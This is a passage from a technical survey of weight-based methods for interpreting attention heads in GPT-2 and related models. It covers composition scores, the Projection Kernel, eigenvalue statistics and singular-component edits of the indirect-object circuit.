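The same procedure explained more than 50% for many other late heads, so zero is the wrong baseline for head 10.7's 76.9%, though none of the others scored as high. The result also depends on the measure. The procedure preserved 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases could not cancel out.

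The QK restriction is also lenient, because it keeps the head's real attention weights for the remaining tokens. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding vector, which explained 25%. Including related words and fitting a scale and an offset for each token raised this to 61%. The weights give a good account of what the head writes but a less complete account of when it attends.

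The QK test also worked as a search method. When McDougall and colleagues applied it to every head in GPT-2 medium, the two that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on the indirect-object task.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) independently tested the same explanation in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, using prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 such prompts. When they multiplied by ten the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false answer, the number of true answers rose to 5,274. When they changed random heads in the same layers instead, the model still mostly repeated the false answer.

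These heads suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true, as McDougall and colleagues' account predicts. When Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the prompt instead, the same change reduced correct answers to below 70%.

### Eigenvalues in a minimal circuit

Adhikari trained very small attention-only models on a symbolic version of the indirect-object task. Each sequence contains two names, a repeat of one of them, and a final marker at which the model must predict the other name. The names are drawn from a set of six, which gives 60 possible sequences. A one-layer model with one head gave both names a probability of about 0.5, while one with two heads always predicted the correct name.

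| | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| QK statistic | −0.06 | −0.65 |
| Main negative QK eigenvalue | −5.2 | −17.5 |
| OV eigenvalues | positive | half positive, half complex with negative real parts |
| What the head mainly writes | sum of the two names | correct name minus incorrect name |

Adding the two outputs cancels the wrong name and strengthens the correct one. The OV eigenvalues fit this account, since the first head copies both names while the second has to promote one and suppress the other. Adhikari's separate measurement of what each head writes also supports this account.

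The QK eigenvalues are harder to interpret. In the first head, an eigenvalue of −5.2 nearly cancels a complex pair, 2.3 ± 1.6i, which explains the statistic of −0.06. Adhikari takes the −17.5 in the second head as a sign of strong suppression, but part of that value could come from an offset that the softmax cancels.

The model also has only one layer, so its answer depends only on where the final marker attends. Most of the QK circuit describes how names would attend to other names, which doesn't affect the answer, but the eigenvalues depend on the whole circuit. The QK circuit also leaves out position, which affects attention. When Adhikari gave all names the same embedding, the first head's attention pattern looked unchanged, so the QK statistic can't explain where that head attends.

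### Applying a head twice

In *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, Feng and Li (2026) look for a different pattern in W_OV, without the embedding and unembedding. They ask whether W_OV² ≈ α W_OV, meaning that applying the matrix twice has about the same effect as applying it once, up to a constant α. If this holds exactly, every eigenvalue is either 0 or α, so the positivity statistic of W_OV is 1 if α is positive and −1 if it is negative.

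Their score is the squared cosine between W_OV² and W_OV, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 if W_OV² = αW_OV for any nonzero α, positive or negative. The diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 scores 0.96. The non-normal matrix M scores 0.995, although it mostly predicts A after B, so a high score is not evidence of copying either.

Feng and Li computed the score for all 15,936 heads in six models with 2.8 billion to 235 billion parameters. Between 3.98% and 8.00% of the heads in each model scored at least 0.9. When they paired each head's W_O with the W_V of another head in the same layer, no pair reached 0.9, and the typical score was about 0.0001. In the three largest models, 69% to 76% of the high-scoring heads had a negative α, so they would reverse their own output if it were fed back through them. Elhage and colleagues suggested that heads with large negative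 eigenvalues that attend mainly to the current token may delete information from the stream. Feng and Li did not test what the heads in their study do.

They tested which property of the weights produces the pattern. For 7,304 heads in nine models, they scrambled how each head's input directions map to its output directions, but kept the singular values, the subspaces the head reads from and writes to, and the angles between those subspaces. The median score fell from 0.336 to 0.0001. The scrambling didn't change effective rank, norms or subspace overlap, so these can't account for the pattern.

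Finally, Feng and Li ran four models on ordinary text and recorded the outputs of 542 heads, half with high scores and half with low ones. They multiplied each output by the head's own W_OV and compared the direction of the result with that of the original output. The median squared cosine was between 0.84 and 0.89 for high-scoring heads and about 0.01 for low-scoring ones. This shows that the pattern holds for vectors that occur in practice, which does not follow from the weights alone.

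Feng and Li call this a consistency check, not an intervention, because they did the second multiplication outside the model. They didn't change the model's computation or measure any effect on its predictions, so the test can't show that the model ever applies a head twice or that its behaviour depends on the pattern.

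## Alignment between heads: composition score, cosine and subspace overlap

Rank, norms and eigenvalue signs mostly describe one head at a time. To find out which heads work together, researchers compare the directions an earlier head writes to with the directions a later head reads from. The three common measures for this comparison can give very different results for the same pair of heads.

### Three measures and one example

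The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, is

C = ‖W′W‖_F / (‖W′‖_F ‖W‖_F)

where W is the earlier head's W_OV and W′ belongs to the later head. W′ is W_QKᵀ for Q-composition, W_QK for K-composition and W_OV for V-composition. Doubling either matrix leaves the score unchanged. The score is zero if the later head reads none of the directions the earlier head writes to.

The singular value decomposition shows what goes into the score. Suppose the earlier head writes along directions u_j with singular values σ_j, and the later head reads along directions v_i with singular values τ_i. Then

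C² = Σ_i Σ_j (τ_i² / Στ²) (σ_j² / Σσ²) (v_i · u_j)²

All the directions have length one, so v_i · u_j is the cosine of the angle between v_i and u_j. The squared score is therefore an average of squared cosines that gives the strongest directions the most weight.

A simpler measure uses only one of these cosines, |v_1 · u_1|, between the direction the earlier head writes to most strongly and the direction the later head reads from most strongly. It takes the absolute value because the decomposition leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary. Mechanistic Validity uses this measure in *B04 — Weight Alignment*.

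The Projection Kernel leaves out the strengths altogether and compares two subspaces. To define it, we pick one unit vector from each subspace so that the angle between them is as small as possible. This is the first principal angle, θ_1. We then repeat the search among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until the subspaces run out of dimensions. The Projection Kernel is

PK = Σ cos² θ_i

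For heads of dimension 64, the subspace overlap ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. It can be computed without finding the principal angles, because the sum of their squared cosines equals Σ_i Σ_j (v_i · u_j)². The terms in this double sum are the same squared cosines as in the composition score, but without weights.

Suppose e1, e2 and e3 are perpendicular unit vectors. The earlier head writes along e1 with strength 10 and along e2 with strength 1, and the later head reads e2 with strength 2 and e3 with strength 1.

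| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top cosine | e1 · e2 | 0 |
| Composition score | (2 × 1) / (√101 × √5) | 0.089 |
| Projection Kernel | one shared direction, e2 | 1 out of 2 |

The later head uses the earlier head's output, and e2 is the direction it reads most strongly. The top cosine is zero because the earlier head writes more strongly along e1. This example shows that sequential composition doesn't require a high top cosine, contrary to *B04 — Weight Alignment*. The page also treats alignment between an early W_OV and a late W_QK as evidence of V-composition, although a connection into W_QK is Q- or K-composition.

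The top cosine can also be unstable. If a head's two largest singular values are 1.01 and 1.00, a small change in training can swap their order. The cosine could then jump from 0 to 1 even though the head has hardly changed.

The Projection Kernel measures how many directions the heads share, even if almost nothing passes along them, while the composition score measures how much would get through if the earlier head's inputs were spread equally over all directions. If the earlier head wrote along e2 with a strength of only 0.001, the Projection Kernel would still be 1, but the composition score would fall to about 0.00009.

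The maximum composition score also depends on effective rank. The score can reach 1 only if both heads use a single direction. Two heads that each have 64 equal singular values and share the same directions score 1/√64, or 0.125. In the example, the singular values would allow a score of at most 0.89. A pair of low-rank heads can therefore score higher than a pair of high-rank heads whose directions match perfectly.

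### Chance values

Random directions have some overlap, so none of these measures averages zero for unrelated heads. The chance value of the composition score follows from the average squared cosine between two random directions. In d dimensions, a unit vector's squared cosines with the d axes add up to 1. If the vector points in a random direction, each squared cosine has the same average, which must be 1/d. The same average holds for any two independent random directions.

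In GPT-2 small, every term (v_i · u_j)² therefore averages 1/768 when the directions are random. C² is a weighted average of these terms, so it also averages 1/768, and the square root of that is 0.036. The singular values and the head dimension don't change this value, but they affect how far individual scores stray from it.

The Projection Kernel sums 64 × 64 = 4,096 such terms, giving 4,096/768, or 5.33. For the top cosine, we need the average of the absolute value instead of the square. A cosine in a high-dimensional space is close to normally distributed with variance 1/d, so its absolute value averages √(2/(πd)).

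| Measure | Chance value | Width 768, head dimension 64 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | 1/√d | 0.036 | 1 |
| Top cosine | √(2/(πd)) | 0.029 | 1 |
| Projection Kernel | m²/d, for head dimension m | 5.33 | 64 |

The spread around these values matters when researchers search for the highest-scoring pairs. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. Among that many independent random pairs, we would expect the largest top cosine to be about 0.14, nearly five times the average. The Projection Kernel varies much less because it sums thousands of terms. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximation that gives a standard deviation of about 0.11 for random subspaces, so even an overlap of 6 would be very unlikely by chance. Overlaps between real heads vary more than this approximation predicts.

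### The 2021 diagram and its correction

Elhage and colleagues first used the composition score on a two-layer attention-only model. They subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape and drew a diagram of the connections that remained. It showed no substantial Q- or V-composition. The only K-composition was between one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads that turned out to be the induction heads.

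Most pairs of heads scored well below the random average. A pair can score close to zero if one head writes to parts of the residual stream that the other doesn't read.

Chris Olah, a member of the team, later published a correction. To save time on large matrices, their software moved a matrix from the front of a product to the back. This preserves the non-zero eigenvalues, which are the same for AB and BA, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) and B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then AB is zero while BA has a norm of 1.

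For K-composition, the intended quantity and one of the versions the software actually computed were:

intended: ‖W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ W_O W_V‖_F

computed: ‖W_K′ W_O W_V W_Q′ᵀ‖_F

where primes mark the later head. The second product contains W_V W_Q′ᵀ, which compares what the earlier head reads with what the later head's query reads. In an induction circuit these should match. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the previous-token head reads the first "cat" and the induction head's query reads the second. The faulty formula therefore responded strongly to induction circuits and filtered out other kinds of composition.

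In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there are more connections. The original showed only one head supplying all the induction heads. The main addition is a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, which two of the induction heads also use. Olah doesn't say whether most pairs still score below random after the correction.

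The team also tested V-composition with an ablation. They fixed all attention patterns at their normal values, then removed the part of the computation where one head's values depend on another head's output. This had only a small effect on the loss, so V-composition was unimportant in this model, even when all pairs of heads are counted together. Because the patterns were fixed, the test did not measure Q- or K-composition.

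### Composition scores during training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the K-composition score through training in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Their model also had two layers and no MLP layers, with about 3 million parameters. Its residual stream had 256 dimensions, which gives a chance value of 0.0625. They divided training into stages using a measure of how many changes to the weights leave the loss unaffected, then looked for what the model learned in each stage.

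| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer sequences, and the future induction circuit's heads began to compose |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads became induction heads, and predictions late in a text improved |

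Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit were in place before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. If so, a weight measure could give warning of an ability before behavioural tests detect it. The measure may change only shortly before attention patterns do, however, since they also report that some first-layer heads began attending more to the previous token in the second stage.

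Hoogland and colleagues used composition scores to decide which first-layer heads belonged to the circuit, so those heads were bound to have high scores by the end of training, and only the timing of the rise is informative. A stronger test would pick the heads by their final attention patterns alone, or use early scores to predict which heads will form the circuit in a new training run.

### Objections to the composition score

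Yamagiwa and colleagues propose replacing the composition score with the Projection Kernel, mainly because they object that a few strong directions dominate the score. In most of the five highest-scoring pairs for each kind of composition in GPT-2 small, they found that 10 to 100 of the 4,096 terms made up nearly all of the squared score. The terms of the Projection Kernel contributed much more evenly.

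This is a fault only for some purposes. If a head writes ten times as strongly along one direction as along another, that direction will usually carry more of its output, so a measure of influence should give it more weight. But if the strong direction carries something that nearly every head writes, such as a constant offset, the score will be high for many unrelated pairs of heads.

They also object that the score depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. For any invertible matrix A, the product W′W equals (W′A)(A⁻¹W), but the norms of the two factors can change, and the score changes with them. This is also true of the Projection Kernel. Suppose the earlier head writes only along (1, 0) and the later head reads only along (1, 1), which gives an overlap of 0.5. If A is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 3, the later head reads along (1, 3) while the earlier one still writes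 along (1, 0), and the overlap drops to 0.1.

Both measures are unchanged if A is a rotation. Other choices of A can change the measures, but in a model with layer normalisation they also change what the model computes, because stretching the stream unevenly changes the lengths by which the model divides.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also infer that the composition score is sensitive to the size of the norms, because V-composition scores in GPT-2 small tend to be lower for pairs whose norms have a larger product (rank correlation −0.386). The norm can't be the direct cause, since multiplying a matrix by a constant leaves its score unchanged. Heads with large norms probably differ in other ways, such as how unequal their singular values are or their depth, since the norm of W_QK tends to fall with depth and that of W_OV tends to rise.

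The score also changes substantially when researchers fold layer normalisation into the weights, which is a stronger reason for caution.

### Agreement overall, disagreement at the top

The two measures rank all 9,504 head pairs in GPT-2 small similarly. The agreement disappeared when Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only pairs in the top 3% on at least one measure.

| Composition | Rank correlation, all pairs | Rank correlation, top pairs |
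|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.885 | −0.251 |
| K | 0.844 | −0.110 |
| V | 0.866 | 0.186 |

Part of this drop comes from how the pairs were selected. A pair that is unremarkable on one measure gets into the sample only if it is high on the other, which lowers the correlation between any two measures that don't agree perfectly. More tellingly, many pairs in the top 3% by composition score had small overlaps. Researchers usually look only at the highest-scoring pairs, so the choice of measure largely determines which connections they investigate.

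Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the Projection Kernel with the composition score in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. They looked at the connections from the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The Projection Kernel was high for both connections and low for all other pairs. The composition score was high for only one of the two connections, and was relatively high for many other pairs. They conclude that the Projection Kernel shows the circuit more clearly. This assumes that both previous-token heads feed into the induction head, which an ablation would have to confirm.

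In GPT-2 small, they drew the 20 strongest connections of each kind. The composition score's diagram contained 16 heads with a known role in the indirect-object task or a closely related one, and 30 heads without. Many of those 30 were in early layers, and some of the strongest connections for V-composition ran all the way from layer 1 to layer 11. The Projection Kernel's diagram included more of the known heads and several connections that earlier work had established:

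- Inhibition head 8.10 had a high Q-composition overlap with name mover 9.6 and with backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6.
- Previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 had high K-composition overlaps with induction heads.

### Finding heads with known functions

To quantify this difference, Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether highly ranked pairs contain heads with known functions. They used the labels of Wang and colleagues and added more previous-token and induction heads, which gave 36 labelled heads out of 144. At each point in each measure's ranking of pairs, they calculated precision (the share of heads found so far that have a label) and recall (the share of all labelled heads found so far).

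The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) summarises the result. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads have labels. The comparison also included a simplified composition score, computed from single matrices such as W_O and W_Q, and two general measures of matrix similarity, linear CKA and Procrustes similarity.

| Measure | Q | K | V | Average |
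|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |
| Simplified composition score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

The composition score was useful for K-composition, but its average of 0.265 is barely better than chance. The Projection Kernel did best for Q and K, but for V it was only slightly above chance and well behind the two general measures. The two general measures and the simplified score share a drawback, which is that they use the separate matrices, so their values depend on a head's arbitrary internal coordinates.

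This test is also indirect, because it counts labelled heads instead of correct connections. A high overlap between a duplicate-token head and a backup name mover would count as a success even if neither affects the other. Most heads in the indirect-object circuit are in the second half of the model, so a measure that favoured late layers would score higher. The test also counts a real connection between two unlabelled heads as an error. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may capture relationships that these labels leave out.

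To test whether heads with the same function use similar subspaces, they also compared matrices of the same type, such as the query matrices of two heads, and counted a pair as correct if both heads had the same label. Correct pairs are very rare. For example, only 15 of the 10,296 pairs are two induction heads, so a random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.0015 for that class. The average PR-AUC over classes and matrix types was 0.047 for the Projection Kernel and 0.013 for the composition score.

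In the same ranking, the chance that a correct pair ranked above an incorrect one was 0.809 for the Projection Kernel and 0.785 for the composition score, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Heads with the same function therefore tend to share subspaces. But a high overlap is still weak evidence that two particular heads have the same function, because incorrect pairs are much more numerous.

### Replications in two other models

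Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated both tests on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, using labels from earlier work on the indirect-object task in those models. The values below are PR-AUCs. The chance level depends on how many heads have labels, so the values can be compared within a column but not across models.

| Test and measure | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
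| Labelled heads, Projection Kernel | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Labelled heads, composition score | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Same function, Projection Kernel | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Same function, composition score | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

The Projection Kernel did better on these averages in both models, but its advantage was less consistent in Qwen2. There, the composition score did slightly better for V-composition (0.156 against 0.137) and was more likely to rank a same-function pair above a different-function pair (0.804 against 0.781). The simplified composition score came fairly close to the Projection Kernel at finding labelled heads in both models, with averages of 0.224 and 0.222.

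Qwen2's heads share key and value matrices in groups, so an earlier head's output has the same K- and V-composition overlap with every head in a group. All three models have fewer than a billion parameters, and all the labels come from one task, so the results don't establish how the Projection Kernel performs on large models or other kinds of circuits.

### Connections the Projection Kernel misses

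Some well-established connections have small overlaps. In the indirect-object circuit, duplicate-token and induction heads pass a signal about the repeated name to the inhibition heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that none of the overlaps between these heads' outputs and the inhibition heads' keys is among the 30 strongest. For V-composition, only one of the 20 strongest connections links two labelled heads, from name mover 10.0 to backup name mover 11.3. The standard example of V-composition, from duplicate-token head 3.0 to inhibition head 7.9, is not among those 20.

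A likely reason is that such a signal needs very few directions. If two heads of dimension 64 share one direction exactly and the rest of their subspaces are random, their expected overlap is 1 + 63²/767, or 6.17, compared with 5.33 for unrelated heads. Pairs whose subspaces overlap slightly in many directions can easily rank higher. The composition score can also miss the connection if the shared direction is weak in either head, which is why Merullo and colleagues scored individual singular components instead of whole heads.

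The measure also leaves out much of what the heads compute. For Q-composition, it compares the earlier head's W_O with the later head's W_Q. It omits W_V, which determines what the earlier head writes, and W_K, which determines what the query will match. It also omits the MLP layers, which can transform the earlier head's output before the later head reads it. Because it compares whole subspaces, it can't show at which token a connection matters. For example, inhibition heads influence name movers through the query at the final token, but the overlap between their weights is the same at every position.

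Yamagiwa and colleagues also used the overlaps to look for hubs, heads that many others seem to write to or read from. Head 4.7 in GPT-2 small stood out because its value matrix overlaps strongly with the outputs of many earlier heads, and its own output overlaps strongly with the queries, keys and values of many later ones. They inferred that it might attend mainly to its own position and pass information on, and its attention patterns confirmed that it attends to its own position.

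Here a weight measure led to a hypothesis that a behavioural test could check, but the test confirmed only where the head attends. The residual stream already carries the earlier heads' outputs to later layers, so the model may not need head 4.7 to relay them. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave this question open, and ablating the head would be a first step towards answering it.

### Weighting directions by the data

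None of these measures uses the vectors that actually occur in the residual stream. The composition score treats all input directions as equally common, but real vectors vary much more along some directions than others, and accounting for this can change the result completely.

In the earlier example, suppose the first head maps direction a to e1 with strength 10 and direction b to e2 with strength 1. If the stream typically varies by 0.1 along a and 10 along b, the head's outputs typically have size 1 along e1 and 10 along e2. Replacing the strengths with these sizes raises the composition score from 0.089 to 0.89 and the top cosine from 0 to 1. The Projection Kernel stays at 1 out of 2 because it depends only on which directions the heads use.

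Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a measure with this kind of weighting to compare heads in the same layer. They describe what a head reads by the matrix M = W_OVᵀ W_OV, which contains its reading directions and their squared singular values. W_OV W_OVᵀ does the same for what it writes. The similarity of two heads a and b is the cosine between their matrices, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers:

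S = ⟨M_a, M_b⟩ / (‖M_a‖_F ‖M_b‖_F)

Here ⟨M_a, M_b⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Both S and the composition score give more weight to strong directions, but only S equals 1 for two identical heads whatever their effective rank.

To take the data into account, Bushnaq and colleagues collect the vectors that the heads read on real text and subtract their average. They then find the perpendicular axes along which these vectors vary and scale W_OV along each axis by the amount of variation. A direction in which the vectors never vary therefore has no effect on the comparison.

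Weighting also requires a different baseline. Without it, two random heads have an expected similarity of about m/(d + m + 1). For their model, with width 768 and head dimension 128, this is 0.143, and a simulation with 1,000 random pairs gave the same value. No such formula exists with weighting, so they apply the same scaling to random matrices and average the similarities. When most of the variation lies in a few directions, unrelated heads can overlap more than the formula predicts.

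Bushnaq and colleagues applied the measure to the second layer of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, where most heads attend to the previous token to some degree, to find out whether these heads all carry the same information. Compared with random matrices, the heads were about as similar or slightly less similar in what they read, and about as similar or slightly more similar in what they write. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the heads mostly carry different information about the previous token.

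The weighting also lets researchers study one behaviour at a time. A second analysis covered only the tokens, about 16% of the total, at which a particular part of the key weights matters. This part responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. The heads again read from rather different directions, but wrote to somewhat more similar ones than random matrices would.

This approach makes the measure depend on the choice of text, and avoiding that dependence was one of the main attractions of working from the weights. The measure also still compares only directions. The weighting reflects which vectors are available to a head, but the head's output depends on which of them it attends to. Filtering the tokens only partly addresses this. A composition score between an earlier and a later head could use the same weighting, as in the example above. Bushnaq and colleagues did not compare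 heads across layers, so their results don't show whether the weighted score would find known connections more reliably.

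## Splitting a head into singular components

A composition score for a whole head can miss a signal that passes along only one of the head's 64 directions. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix into single-direction pieces and scored each piece separately. They then removed high-scoring pieces from the model to see whether its behaviour changed.

### Scoring one component at a time

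The singular value decomposition writes W_OV as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W_OV = σ_0 u_0 w_0ᵀ + σ_1 u_1 w_1ᵀ + … + σ_63 u_63 w_63ᵀ

Each piece, or singular component, reads along w_k and writes along u_k with strength σ_k. If we put one component in place of the whole W_OV in the composition score, we get

C_k = ‖W′ u_k‖ / ‖W′‖_F

where W′ is the later head's matrix. The strength σ_k cancels, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The whole-head score C is related to the component scores by

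C² = Σ_k (σ_k² / Σσ²) C_k²

so its square is an average of the squared component scores, weighted by the squared singular values. A weak component can match the later head very well and still hardly affect this average.

In the earlier example with a whole-head score of 0.089, the first head writes along e1 with strength 10 and along e2 with strength 1. The e1 component scores 0, and the e2 component scores 2/√5, or 0.89, but gets only 1/101 of the weight.

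A whole-head score can hide a link between two heads even when all of a head's directions are equally strong. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each have 64 equal singular values, share one direction exactly and are otherwise unrelated. The component that writes along the shared direction scores 0.125, about 3.5 times the chance value of 0.036, while the whole head scores 0.039, barely above chance.

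Because σ_k cancels, a component can also score highly when the head writes almost nothing along it. A high score therefore has to be checked by editing the model. The full procedure is:

1. Compute W_OV for the earlier head and decompose it. Number the components from zero, starting with the largest singular value, so that 8.6.2 is the third-strongest component of head 8.6.
2. Choose the later head's matrix for the type of composition, such as W_QKᵀ for Q-composition.
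3. Compute the 64 component scores and look for one far above the rest.
4. Set that component's singular value to zero.
5. Split the edited matrix into two factors, because the model's code uses W_O and W_V separately. If U has the writing directions as columns, Vᵀ has the reading directions as rows, and S′ is the diagonal matrix of edited singular values, the new factors are W_O = U√S′ and W_V = √S′Vᵀ.
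6. Run the edited model and measure the change in its behaviour.

The new factors don't have to resemble the original ones, since only their product affects the output. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) has components of strength 3 and 1. Removing the weaker one leaves rows (0, 3) and (0, 0). Splitting this edited matrix gives a W_O with rows (√3, 0) and (0, 0) and a W_V with rows (0, √3) and (0, 0). GPT-2 also adds a bias b_V to each value, expressed in the old internal coordinates. Since the attention weights sum to one, this bias only adds the constant vector W_O b_V to the head's output, and a researcher can move that vector into the layer's output bias before the edit.

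### Testing the scores on the indirect-object circuit

Merullo and colleagues started with pairs of heads that earlier work had connected. Whole-head composition scores did not reliably distinguish these partners from random heads, but component scores often did. When they scored inhibition head 8.6 against name mover 9.9, component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average of the head's components. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which scored highly with the inhibition heads. On random sequences with some repeated tokens, these two components separated the repeated tokens from the others quite well.

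They measured the effect of an edit with an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score is 1 if all the attention is on the correct name and −1 if it is all on that first mention.

Removing the highest-scoring component from one inhibition head lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. These drops are sizeable for removing one direction from one head, since the other three inhibition heads still worked normally. Merullo and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping one component in each inhibition head and removing the rest.

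| Components kept in the inhibition heads | Average inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.7 |
| The one with the highest composition score in each head | 0.3 |
| The one with the largest singular value in each head | 0.04 |

The comparison between the last two edits is the paper's best evidence for the component scores, because both edits keep the same number of directions. The four directions chosen by component score, out of 256, preserved about 43% of the inhibition score, while the four strongest preserved about 6%. Keeping the chosen four still lost more than half of the score, so the other components together also matter.

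To find out what the signal represents, Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of the direction that component 8.10.1 writes along. Multiples of one sign shifted head 9.9's attention away from the first name in the prompt, and multiples of the other sign shifted it away from the second, whichever name was correct. The component therefore carries information about the order of the names, not their identity. Random heads and other components did not have this effect.

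Editing along a chosen direction can be misleading, because an unusual value may activate a route that the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues took the direction they had identified from component scores and swapped the signal along it between pairs of nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the model's margin between the two names and switched its answer in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had found by optimising for this purpose was slightly more effective, removing 111.5% of the margin and switching 45.1% of answers.

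The same signal matters in a task with longer lists. The model reads a list of objects, then a second list with one object missing, and has to name the missing one. By setting the values of three inhibition components, Merullo and colleagues raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four. The experiment shows that these components can control which object the model picks. It doesn't provide a way to improve accuracy when the answer is unknown, because they chose the values using the position of the correct answer.

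### Where the component scores failed

For K-composition, no component of previous-token head 4.11 stood out when scored against induction head 5.5. We should expect this if the link is broad, since copying a token's identity takes many directions. Li found that the whole-head score does detect this link. Component scores are better suited to narrow signals and whole-head scores to broad ones, so a researcher who doesn't know which kind to expect needs both.

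The second failure was a component with a high score but almost no effect on the task. Component 8.3.0, from head 8.3, had the highest score against name mover 9.9 of any component in the earlier heads, but removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

Merullo and colleagues then looked for another function by running the model on web text. Head 8.3 often attended to words that could plausibly come next. In a test with 84 verb-noun pairs, it gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suited the verb, such as "pork" after "eating", and about 5% to nouns that didn't. Adding a large multiple of the 8.3.0 direction to the stream raised head 9.9's attention to the same words, but the effect was inconsistent and the average rose only from 9% to 12%. The link may therefore serve a different task, but its function remains unclear.

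Five high-scoring components were removed to test their effect on head 9.9. Removing three of them clearly affected the indirect-object task, while removing the other two, 8.3.0 and the component from head 7.3, had no clear effect.

### Starting from a known circuit

Merullo and colleagues also report recovering most of the indirect-object circuit from the weights alone. They started with component 7.9.6 and looked for earlier heads with high scores into it and later heads with high scores out of it. Heads from the known circuit stood out more clearly than with whole-head scores.

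But they knew where to start only because Wang and colleagues had already found head 7.9 by running the model. GPT-2 small has 9,216 W_OV components, and the weights don't indicate which of them belong to an interesting circuit. The comparison was also visual, with the known heads circled on a chart and no count of how many heads outside the circuit would pass a fixed threshold.

For each type of composition, GPT-2 small has 608,256 ways to pair a component with a later head. Even if only one unrelated pair in a thousand had an unusually high score, a search of all these pairs would return about 600 false leads.

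Merullo and colleagues' search for new links, which turned up 8.3.0, also started from a known head. It produced candidates in four heads that nobody had connected with copying, but they had to run the model on text to find out what these candidates do. They acknowledge that they relied on prior knowledge of GPT-2 small and could not identify a component's function from the weights. In Pythia-160M, they first used path patching to find an inhibition head, then found that one component carried most of its signal. This suggests that narrow signals are not peculiar to GPT-2, but they did not discover this head from its weights either.

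To support that stronger claim, researchers would need to rank every link in a model with no known circuits, then test the highest-ranked links against a random sample.

### Which components a head uses on a prompt

A component score is the same for every prompt, although a head may use different components on different text. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, therefore decomposed the attention scores that heads produce on actual prompts. If u_k and v_k are now the query and key directions of W_QK, then

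score(i, j) = Σ_k σ_k (u_kᵀ x_i)(v_kᵀ x_j)

They call the component behind each term an orthogonal slice. A slice contributes a lot when the stream vectors at both positions have large components along its two directions. A slice with a small singular value can therefore contribute more than one with a large singular value.

To pick out the important slices, they set aside the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less and keep the rest. For example, if the terms are 9, 4, 2, −1 and −3, the last three add up to −2, so the slices that contributed 9 and 4 remain.

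They applied this to 256 indirect-object prompts, looking at cases where a head gave more than half its attention to one token. Heads typically used 20 or fewer of their 64 slices, and often only two or three. The numbers were also small on unrelated text. The slices differed between heads in ways that fit their functions:

| Head | Function | Slices used |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | previous-token | mainly one |
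| 8.6 | inhibition | about six, consistently the same |
| 9.9 | name mover | a larger set, with many recurring |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | a broad range |

Head 3.0 has to check whether two tokens are identical, which takes many directions of W_QK. Head 4.11 only has to detect that two positions are adjacent, so one direction of W_QK is enough to determine where it attends, although its W_OV needs many directions to pass on the information at that position.

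The selection rule tends to give small numbers because it lets positive terms cancel negative ones. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) provides a stronger test, using a separate measure of how unevenly the slices contribute in heads from Pythia-160M's indirect-object circuit. The contributions became more concentrated during training, but this trend disappeared when the singular directions were randomly rotated and the singular values kept. The concentration therefore depends on the directions and can't be explained by a few large singular values. In some heads, the slices with the smallest singular values contributed the most.

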